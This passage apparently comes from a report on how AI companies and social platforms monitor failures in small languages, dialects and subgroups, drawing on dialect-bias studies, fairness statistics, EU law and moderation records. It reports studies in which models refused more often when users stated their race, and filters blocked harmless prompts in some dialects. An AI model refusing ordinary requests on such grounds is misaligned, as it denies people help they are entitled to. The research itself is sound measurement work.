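Collecting data for longer can bring a small group above the minimum if new people keep arriving. In the Igala example, with 40 topics, the number of users would have to grow from 300 to about 680 for each topic to have 17. This would take three weeks if everyone who used the assistant each week was new, and eight weeks if 60 new people arrived each week. If the same 300 people kept returning, collecting for longer would not help, because the threshold counts people rather than conversations.

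One report for a longer period can also use less of the privacy budget than several reports for shorter periods. Knop and Liu explain that the budgets of separate analyses of the same data add up. Similarly, eight weekly reports, each with ε = 1, could expose someone who used the assistant every week to a total budget of 8, while a single report for all eight weeks could stay at 1.

The drawback is delay, because a wrong dose could harm children for two months before the topic became large enough to publish, and the company might have replaced the model by then. A higher sampling rate avoids some of this delay. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sampled more conversations than before and published more detailed data by month. But a higher rate also removes some of the privacy that sampling provides, because an attacker can be more certain that a person's conversation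 is in the data.

#### Coarser topics

Combining the 40 Igala topics into eight would give each about 37 users, and the company would almost certainly publish all eight. One classifier in OpenAI's study had 333 labels, so a language would need at least 33,300 users to have 100 in every label. With the study's 24 broader topics, 2,400 could be enough.

The details a company gives up affect which failures it can find. Clio tends to group conversations by topic rather than language, so Hausa questions about fever syrup end up in the same cluster as English ones. A company looking for failures in Hausa would do better to group the fever syrup questions with other Hausa questions about health. That category would be less specific, but if its failure rate were high, the company would at least know which language to investigate.

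#### Restricted access

A company can also let a few trusted people see results that would be too risky to publish. Anthropic already does this for safety runs. It could let Hausa-speaking reviewers examine small clusters in the same secure environment, then report only whether they found a problem and how serious it was. The main difficulties would be hiring reviewers for many languages and preventing them from misusing the data, especially if they belonged to a community so small that they might recognise someone.

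Outside researchers currently have less access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose their own questions but saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic staff reviewed every open-ended cluster before sharing it, which made the pilot slow and expensive. Adding reviewers for small languages would slow the process further.

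Publishing how much data is missing would pose much less risk to privacy. For each language with enough users to report safely, Anthropic could state how many conversations it sampled and what share fell into clusters that it deleted or merged. Researchers could then tell whether a published study covered most Hausa conversations or almost none, without learning what any Hausa speaker had asked.

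## Small communities within widely used languages

To calculate a failure rate for a group, a company has to know which conversations come from its members. Software can label a conversation as English or Arabic, but normally nothing shows that the user speaks a particular dialect, has epilepsy or belongs to a small church. Even a full count of conversations in every language would therefore not help a group that has no language of its own.

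A combined rate for English can hide a problem in one dialect, just as a combined rate for all traffic can hide a problem in a small language. Suppose an audit samples 350,000 English conversations, 1,750 of them from speakers of one dialect. If a failure occurs in 0.05% of English conversations generally but in 1% of theirs, the dialect adds about 17 failures to an expected 175, an increase that could easily be due to chance. If the conversations were labeled by dialect, an analyst would find about 17 failures among the 1,750, where the normal rate predicts about one.

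### One label for every kind of Arabic

Clio uses a model to name the main languages of each conversation. In the 2024 version, Anthropic told the model to answer "'Arabic' and not 'Tripolitanian Arabic'" (the dialect of western Libya). Broad labels are easier to check, and Anthropic validated them with standard language software, but they group users in Tripoli with users in Casablanca. An analyst could have Claude select conversations in one dialect before clustering, as Anthropic did with conversations about American politics. Anthropic's accuracy tests treated Arabic as a single language, so they do not show how well this would work.

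Dialect can affect how safely a model answers. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three Arabic models on 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. The table shows the share of answers that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial, averaged over 11 kinds of harm.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Average of five dialects | Difference in points (95% interval) |
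|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% | +3.9 (+2.7 to +5.1) |

Dialect changes ALLaM's rates for individual categories of request, but the changes cancel out, so the model looks unaffected overall. Its rate for requests about weapons of mass destruction fell from 19.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 11.4% in the dialects, while its rate for intellectual property rose by about ten percentage points.

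Some of the most serious categories were too small to interpret. ALLaM's rate of unsafe answers about suicide and self-harm rose from 3.6% to 7.3% in Syrian Arabic, but this was an increase from four answers to eight. The statistical test uses only prompts whose result differs between the two versions. If five prompts differ, all five would change in the same direction by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, so at least six must differ to pass the usual 5% test. Gemini 3.5 Flash also wrote the dialect versions, and native speakers checked only 120 Egyptian translations, so some differences may come from unnatural wording.

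The choice of grader mattered more than the dialect. PolyGuard flagged only 6.7% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe, and it ranked the three models in the opposite order, with Karnak safest.

A classifier's accuracy can also vary by dialect. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.85 in Moroccan Arabic and at least 0.95 in the others. They suggest this is because Moroccan vocabulary is more distinctive and the training data contained less of it. But the dataset had less than half as many prompts in Algerian as in Moroccan, and the classifier still scored 0.95 in Algerian. The test was probably easier in Algerian and Palestinian Arabic because a classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts by topic. All the harmless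 prompts in those dialects concerned adult content, and none of the harmful ones did.

The same researchers also gave harmful prompts to seven general models, and an automated grader labelled only 0.2% to 4.6% of the answers unsafe. However, the grader disagreed with a human on 22% of the answers both labelled, and Zaghouani and colleagues think the true rates are higher.

### How models treat dialects of English

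In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for dialect prejudice. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives, even though they described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race. This hidden prejudice was no weaker in larger models or in models trained on human feedback.

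Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated the test on ten open models and added two Nigerian varieties: Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. The models had to judge the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The measure compares how likely a model is to produce an adjective after each version of a sentence:

$$q = \text{score}(\text{adjective} \mid \text{dialect}) - \text{score}(\text{adjective} \mid \text{Standard American English})$$

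The score is the average log-probability of the adjective's tokens, so the average *q* of 0.154 for African American English means that negative adjectives were about 17% more likely ($e^{0.154} \approx 1.17$). They were about 13% more likely for Nigerian Pidgin and 15% less likely for Nigerian Standard English. A company that grouped users by country would therefore combine two groups of Nigerians for whom the models had opposite biases.

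These effects are small, only modestly larger than the differences the researchers got from trivial statements, such as liking red instead of blue. Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which suggests that the models were prejudiced against its speakers and also had trouble processing the text. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. The study measured associations inside the models, so it does not show that a landlord's software would reject anyone. But *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias against African American English grew when models compared two texts, as software might do when it ranks applicants.

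Dialect can also make a model less cautious. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 responses from two open models on gender, race, religion and politics. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, the models refused more often. When the instruction was in African American English or Singapore English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were more negative, especially about politics and religion. But the study used only one wording for each dialect, and the African American English one began "Yo, I'ma need some help". The standard instruction didn't ask for help, so the wording may account for part of the effect.

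Some safety filters for image generators interfere with harmless prompts more often in certain dialects than in standard English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one filter, PromptGuard, interfered with 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with about 20% in standard English. Another filter's block rate for harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher in Chicano English than in standard English. Adding a similar amount of misspelling to standard English did not reproduce the effect. Prompts in Indian English had almost no gap, so a single category for "non-standard English" would hide which speakers are affected.

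Some of this bias comes from the people who label training data. Sabadin and colleagues describe earlier research in which models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect labelled fewer of them as offensive. The problem also affects groups defined by identity. In another study they describe, a widely used toxicity classifier rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored friendly mock insults as real ones.

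Monitoring that relies on detecting users' moods could have a similar weakness. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that one emotion classifier's false-positive rate rose from 25% on tweets with few features of African American English to 60% on tweets with many. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in African American English. OpenAI uses newer reasoning models to search for users whose mood is getting worse, and the accuracy of that search by dialect is unknown.

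### Groups defined by a health condition

A company can measure a very small group if somebody defines it in advance and its members show recognisable signs in their conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column applies those estimates to 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did.

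| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

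To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation and of good and bad responses to it, had mental health experts review them, and used them to measure real traffic. It warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change. It gives no margin of error and does not say how often its detection system is wrong.

Only one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, so even a detector with 99.9% specificity would raise far more false alarms than correct flags. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease. Experts also disagree about how a model should respond to such messages. Clinicians who rated the same responses as desirable or undesirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

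OpenAI's post gives no breakdown by language, country or dialect. If the rate for psychosis or mania were the same everywhere, a language with 100,000 weekly users would have about 70 affected people a week. But some people describe mental distress as physical pain or the work of spirits, and a detector built around other descriptions could miss these. OpenAI consulted clinicians who had practised in 60 countries, which may help, but the post includes no test of whether detection works equally well across languages.

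The method also works only for conditions that show in the text. A person with epilepsy might ask about a new medicine without mentioning the condition. If the answer omits a warning about seizures, a company could not count the omission as a failure for people with epilepsy, even if it had defined that group.

### How groups multiply

Failures may be concentrated in particular combinations of characteristics, such as Arabic-language questions about medicine from one region. With 50 languages, 10 regions and 20 topics, there are 50 × 10 × 20 = 10,000 combinations, or cells. A sample of 700,000 conversations would average 70 per cell, but they would not be spread evenly. If half were in English, the 200 English cells would average 1,750 each and the other 9,800 about 36. A language with 0.1% of the traffic would have 700 conversations across its 200 cells, or 3.5 per cell. Adding a yes-or-no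 category for a health condition would double the number of cells to 20,000.

Checking a system for fairness on each characteristic separately is not enough. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a system that approves all Black men and white women and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the system approves half the people of each gender and half the people of each race. It therefore looks fair on race and gender, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

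However, a combined group can have a high failure rate because two separate effects add up, even if the combination itself has no extra effect. Suppose a model gives bad advice in 1% of conversations, a dialect adds two percentage points and diabetes adds three. The rate is 3% for dialect speakers without diabetes, 4% for people with diabetes who use standard English, and 6% for dialect speakers with diabetes. Many audits would wrongly report the 6% as a special problem for the combined group because it is higher than either of the other rates.

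In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by predicting each combined group's result from its separate characteristics and testing whether the actual result differed. They found that separate effects could explain much of what audits report as bias against combined groups, but a small number of true interactions remained. This makes monitoring easier, because a company can measure separate effects in larger groups and needs enough data from the small combined groups only to measure the interactions.

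### What a subgroup audit can guarantee

Kearns and colleagues define a standard that applies to every group in a chosen collection:

$$\alpha_g \times \beta_g \le \gamma$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is group *g*'s share of the population, $\beta_g$ is the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, and γ is the largest product that the auditor will accept. Suppose a group has 0.1% of the conversations, and the model fails in 51% of them but only 1% of everyone else's. The product is about 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, so the model passes if γ is 0.01. A group whose share is smaller than γ cannot make the model fail the audit. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows an auditor to ignore very small groups, and argue that this is necessary because the data cannot support reliable estimates for them.

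An auditor who wants a guarantee for each group's own failure rate can use a standard bound for the number of conversations needed from each group:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

*K* is the number of groups, ε is the margin of error, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one estimate falls outside that margin. For a margin of five percentage points and a 5% chance of error, an auditor needs about 740 independent conversations for one group. With 10,000 groups, the auditor needs about 2,600 per group, which is 3.5 times as many, and about 26 million in total, even if every group can supply the same number. The bound is conservative, and an auditor looking only for very high failure rates could use fewer.

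In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how many members of a group must get a bad outcome before the result counts as evidence that the group is disadvantaged. If 30% of all people get the bad outcome, at least 6 members of a group of 10 must get it. If 90% of all people get it, no group of fewer than 35 can show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if every member gets it.

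Checking many cells also produces false alarms, as checking many languages does. If the normal failure rate is 1%, three failures in a single cell of 70 conversations would be significant at the usual 5% level, but dividing the 5% among 10,000 cells raises the requirement to eight failures. A cell's true failure rate would then have to be about 14% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

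*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If a group's failure rate is 10 points above everyone else's and the confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 16 points, the score is 4. If the interval runs from −2 to 22 points, the score is zero. The score helps developers avoid changing a model in response to noise, but a small group will often score zero because it has too little data. A company that publishes such scores should therefore also report each group's size and confidence interval.

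Computation also limits how many groups auditors can check. A computer can easily check 10,000 cells, but 30 yes-or-no characteristics have about a billion combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find the worst-treated group when auditors may combine characteristics freely. Ordinary machine-learning methods often work in practice, and Kearns and colleagues used them to search groups defined by 18 characteristics in a real dataset. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method with a guarantee for one version of the problem, but also shows that it cannot extend far beyond that version. All these methods require data on each person's characteristics.

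### Legal limits on inferring who belongs to a group

To find out how a model treats a religious minority or people with a disease, a company might use software to guess which users belong to the group. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals traits such as ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes data that reveals such traits indirectly. For example, the name of a person's spouse can reveal their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, the prohibition could cover a label such as "probably Muslim" or "probably diabetic", even if software inferred it from an ordinary request. A dialect label could also count if it points to an ethnic group.

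The exceptions include explicit consent, and research and statistics where EU or national law allows them with safeguards. A company's legitimate interests, which often justify processing ordinary personal data, are not enough on their own. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but people often mention identifying details in their chats, and these remain after the username is removed.

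Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, not pass the data to others, and delete it once the bias is corrected. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the 2024 version would not cover most monitoring of AI assistants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models.

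Some communities have good reasons to object even when the law permits a company to identify them. In 2013, the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept a register of more than 4,000 people, most of them Roma and many of them children. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples for diabetes research, then learned that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The researchers' university settled with the tribe members in 2010. An AI company's list of probable Roma users could be misused in similar ways, and many people on it would not be Roma. Deleting the list would not remove every risk, because a published result can stigmatise a whole group.

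But other advocates for minorities want more data. The European Network Against Racism has campaigned for governments to collect statistics on racial equality, with people choosing how to identify themselves. Companies could similarly ask volunteers to state their dialect or health condition and share their conversations. The volunteers would give explicit consent, and their labels would be more reliable than guesses by software. But they may use an assistant differently from other members of their group, and very few people may volunteer from a community that distrusts the company.

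Tests with matched prompts don't require researchers to identify users, because the researchers write the prompts themselves. For example, they can test whether a model treats Nigerian Pidgin differently from standard English without labelling any user as Nigerian. These tests don't measure how often Pidgin speakers encounter such differences in real conversations.

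## What content moderation shows about neglected languages

Social media companies have checked posts in dozens of languages for more than a decade, using much the same tools that AI companies use now. Classifiers flag posts that may break the rules, human reviewers judge some of them, and users report others. These systems err by leaving up content that breaks the rules (under-enforcement) or removing content that doesn't (over-enforcement). For an AI assistant, the equivalent errors are giving a harmful answer and refusing a harmless request.

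The incentives are similar too. A company has to pay for a classifier or a team of reviewers even if it earns little from the language. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, argues that companies assign too few moderators and AI systems to markets they see as unprofitable.

The main difference is that outsiders can read public posts. Researchers can collect them, have native speakers label them, and check months later whether they are still online. They can test an assistant with their own prompts, but they cannot study other people's private chats this way. A hateful post also has many readers who might report it, whereas the mother in Kano is the only person who sees the wrong dose.

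### Myanmar, Ethiopia and the documents disclosed in 2021

Facebook gained millions of users in Myanmar before it had the staff to check what they posted. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing problematic posts in early 2015 spoke Burmese. A United Nations mission that investigated violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". Facebook admitted that year that it had not done enough, and it hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

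Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* lists genocide among the consequences of leaving harmful content up, particularly in places where people get most of their news from social media. Nobody has measured how much of the violence in Myanmar was caused by harmful Facebook posts, but Facebook did not dispute that it had acted too slowly.

In 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal company documents. According to Reuters, they showed that in 2020 Facebook had no classifier for misinformation in Burmese, and none for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the main languages of Ethiopia, where a civil war began that November. Facebook replied that it had since introduced hate speech detection in both Ethiopian languages and hired more people familiar with the languages and countries concerned.

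According to the New York Times, the documents also showed that 87% of Facebook's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had only about 10% of the company's daily users. Facebook called the figure incomplete because it left out the company's outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) cites leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content across all languages in 2021. Facebook responded that a better measure is how much hate speech users see, which it put at about 0.05% of content views. That is a reasonable measure of the average user's exposure, but a worldwide average can fall even while exposure rises in a single language, such as Amharic.

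### Too much removed in Arabic, too little in Hebrew

A company can apply the same rules to two languages and still remove too much content in one and too little in the other. This happened on Facebook and Instagram in May 2021, when a dispute over evictions in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Meta, which owns both platforms, hired BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to review its conduct.

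In its September 2022 report, BSR found that over-enforcement was greater in Arabic than in Hebrew, after adjusting for the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine. Under-enforcement seemed greater in Hebrew, though both kinds of error occurred in both languages.

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched for violations much more actively in Arabic. Its rules on terrorist organisations, which reflect legal obligations, added to the difference. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR suggested two other possible causes for Meta to investigate. The Arabic classifier may have made more errors in Palestinian Arabic, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect.

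An invented example shows how this produces opposite errors. Suppose each language has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. In Arabic, a classifier catches 700 of the violations but also removes 990 harmless posts. In Hebrew, the company relies on user reports, so it catches 200 of the violations and removes 50 harmless posts.

| | Violations left up | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
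| Arabic, with a classifier | 300 | 990 |
| Hebrew, with user reports only | 800 | 50 |

Arabic speakers lose 20 times as many harmless posts, while people attacked in Hebrew get much less protection. A weak classifier for a neglected language can therefore reduce one problem but create another. For example, a poor Hausa classifier on an AI assistant might catch more dangerous requests but also block ordinary questions about children's medicine.

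Other failures made the errors worse. On peak days, Meta's caseload rose to as much as ten times its usual level, and the company had too few reviewers in either language. A wrongly removed post could also leave a strike on the user's account, which made later posts harder to find. The strike stayed unless the user appealed. In a separate mistake, Meta began hiding the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results after a contractor copied terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Many people were using the hashtag to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

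BSR could not calculate the error rates needed to determine how biased the moderation was, because Meta did not know how much content broke its rules in each country. User appeals and restored posts provide some evidence of over-enforcement, but Meta had no measure of under-enforcement.

Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* highlights the special operations centre, staffed with native speakers of Arabic and Hebrew, that the company ran during the crisis. BSR counted the centre as good practice. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that it had carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, a new system has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change.

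Meta, citing limited resources, also dropped a recommendation to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. BSR had found that Meta lacked these figures and so could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021.

### What test advertisements can show

Campaigners have tested Facebook by submitting advertisements that clearly break its rules, then withdrawing them before anyone sees them. In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese containing hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all eight. That June, the group reported a similar test with 12 advertisements that called for killing members of Ethiopia's three main ethnic groups. Facebook approved all 12, and Meta replied that it should not have done so. A week later, Global Witness submitted two more in Amharic, and Facebook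 approved those too.

Facebook approved all eight Burmese advertisements, which is enough to rule out a filter that usually works. If it had approved half of such advertisements, the chance of it approving all eight would have been 1 in 256. With 95% confidence, the approval rate was at least 69% for advertisements like the Burmese ones and at least 78% for those like the 12 Ethiopian ones. These limits assume that each approval was independent of the others. If Facebook had no working filter for Burmese, testing one advertisement would have been almost as informative as testing eight.

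The tests cannot show how often Facebook missed hate speech in ordinary posts, because Global Witness chose extreme examples and Facebook reviews advertisements through a separate process. The Burmese and Ethiopian results also do not show that Facebook would have done better in English. If Facebook had reviewed English translations of the eight Burmese advertisements, it would have had to reject at least five for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

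*When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) describes a test in Kenya before the 2022 elections, in which Facebook approved advertisements containing explicit hate speech in both English and Swahili. Olofsson thinks the failure probably reflects weak AI support for some languages. But the approval of the English advertisements suggests that Facebook's review also had problems unrelated to language.

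### Accuracy on ordinary posts

Hate speech classifiers usually look better in published tests than they are in use, because the test sets contain far more hate than real traffic. *NaijaHate* (2024) measured the difference in Nigeria. The researchers drew random samples from 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. Four annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled tweets. The classifiers scored at least twice as high on the usual curated test sets as on the random samples.

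A classifier might catch 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of the others. In a test set where 30% of posts are hateful, 87% of the posts it flags would be hateful. If only 0.29% of posts were hateful, the average rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter across eight languages, that share would fall to about 4%.

*NaijaHate* also estimated that human moderators would have to read about 10,000 flagged Nigerian tweets a day to catch 60% of the hateful ones.

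These results are mostly about English, which made up 77% of the tweets. Nigerian Pidgin made up 7%, and Hausa and Yoruba about 1% each. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would include about 100 in Hausa, and probably none of those would be hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues instead sampled each language separately. They started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets written in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

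Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate. The researchers also found no clear difference in removal rates between languages, but this is only weak evidence that Twitter treated the languages equally. At the average rate of hateful tweets, a random sample of 30,000 tweets in one language would contain about 87 hateful ones. If Twitter had removed 20% of those, the true removal rate for hateful tweets in that language could be anywhere from about 13% to 30%.

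None of the publicly available classifiers could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones, and they did especially badly in non-European languages. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful.

### Is the problem technology or money?

The classifiers were poor at making final decisions but good at choosing which tweets moderators should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators start with the tweets that are most likely to be hateful and attract the most attention. With the number of moderators X reported in 2023, this would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate in the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German benefited substantially, while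 Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "remained effectively unmoderated".

Twitter could have afforded better results. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate would have cost about $21 million a year for German, and 7.9% of Twitter's revenue for all eight languages together. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

The two causes are harder to separate in a neglected language. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough for good results in German, but comparable results in Arabic required at least ten times as many, partly because the classifiers were worse at finding hate in Arabic. So weak technology increases the number of moderators needed. The method also depends on a classifier that ranks harmful content near the top, and the guard models tested on romanised Hindi ranked it barely better than chance.

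*Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of automated moderation in low-resource languages, argues that the lack of data results partly from technology companies' choices. The companies control the posts that researchers would need and invest little in low-profit markets. But the study finds that more data would not be enough, because developers design their language models and text-processing methods around English. These tools can work poorly in languages that build long words from many parts, or for users who mix languages.

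A widely spoken language can be more neglected than a small one. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. According to The Media Leader, a trade publication that covered the study, Arabic and Spanish had 7% as many moderators on X as English for the same amount of content, and Portuguese had 9%. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. YouTube, by contrast, had more moderators relative to content for most of its other languages than for English.

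### What reviewers need to understand

Hiring reviewers helps only if they understand the posts they receive, and translation is an imperfect substitute for knowing the language. In an experiment in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, people judged whether posts broke Facebook's rules, reading them either in the original Mandarin or in English translation. English speakers who read the translations judged the harm differently from native speakers who read the originals. Translation can also change model graders' verdicts.

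The review of Meta's Arabic moderation suggests that a shared language may not be enough either. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of North Africa), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Its comparison of the four (CDT, 2025) draws on interviews with moderators, technology companies, language activists, creators and ordinary users, and on a survey of 562 frequent social media users.

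CDT classifies all four as low-resource, although Tamil and Kiswahili have tens of millions of speakers each. Interviews and a survey of frequent users can show how moderation goes wrong, but not how often.

Reviewers also need to recognise attacks on minorities whose members live in many countries. BSR found that Meta lacked the capacity to handle antisemitic content in the range of languages in which it appeared, including small European ones. A count of German or Arabic reviewers would not show this gap.

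### Reviewers for each official EU language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their moderation twice a year, including how many moderators they have for each official EU language. The first reports in a standard format cover July to December 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, collected the figures for eight platforms. No comparable public figures exist for the people who check AI assistants.

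Platforms report users by country rather than language, so the last column gives Facebook's monthly users (in millions) in the country where each language is most widely spoken. These figures come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and cover January to June 2025. Facebook and Instagram share their moderators.

| Language | Facebook and Instagram | YouTube | TikTok | Snapchat | LinkedIn | X | Pinterest | Facebook users (millions) |
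|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 62 | 30 | 28 | 53 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Croatian | 28 | 63 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Czech | 91 | 74 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Danish | 25 | 24 | 11 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Dutch | 131 | 136 | 55 | 57 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 10.3 |
| English | 308 | 3,543 | 1,321 | 1,123 | 1,460 | 1,088 | 424 | – |
| Estonian | 3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 1 |
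| Finnish | 23 | 51 | 20 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| French | 704 | 266 | 421 | 253 | 19 | 55 | 14 | 42.9 |
| German | 659 | 316 | 366 | 89 | 15 | 43 | 18 | 32.9 |
| Greek | 38 | 99 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Hungarian | 62 | 67 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Irish | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Italian | 433 | 255 | 234 | 51 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 36.5 |
| Latvian | 2 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
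| Lithuanian | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 1 |
| Polish | 126 | 291 | 50 | 49 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Portuguese | 1,923 | 245 | 93 | 35 | 30 | 13 | 15 | 7.8 |
| Romanian | 90 | 183 | 71 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Slovak | 61 | 5 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Slovenian | 13 | 14 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 2,961 | 533 | 336 | 80 | 32 | 36 | 22 | 27.1 |
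| Swedish | 63 | 84 | 46 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |

No platform has moderators for all 24 languages. Maltese has one moderator on Facebook and Instagram and none on any other platform. One person working 40 hours a week covers at most 24% of the hours in the week, even without holidays or sick days.

The number of users explains only part of the pattern. Meta has about 20 German-speaking moderators per million Facebook users in Germany and 18 Slovak-speaking moderators per million in Slovakia. But it has only about two per million in Latvia and five per million in Poland, which has more than seven times as many users as Slovakia. The Spanish and Portuguese figures are not comparable, because Meta's teams for those languages also cover countries outside the EU.

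Staffing can also change quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, TikTok cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11, while Snapchat raised its own from 15 to 56. Snapchat now has 21 moderators per million Danish users, compared with seven for TikTok.

Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok claimed to cover at least one official language in every EU country, although it had no moderators for Maltese or Irish. Both statements can be true because English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland. An AI company could similarly claim to cover Nigeria's official language, English, without checking any conversations in Hausa.

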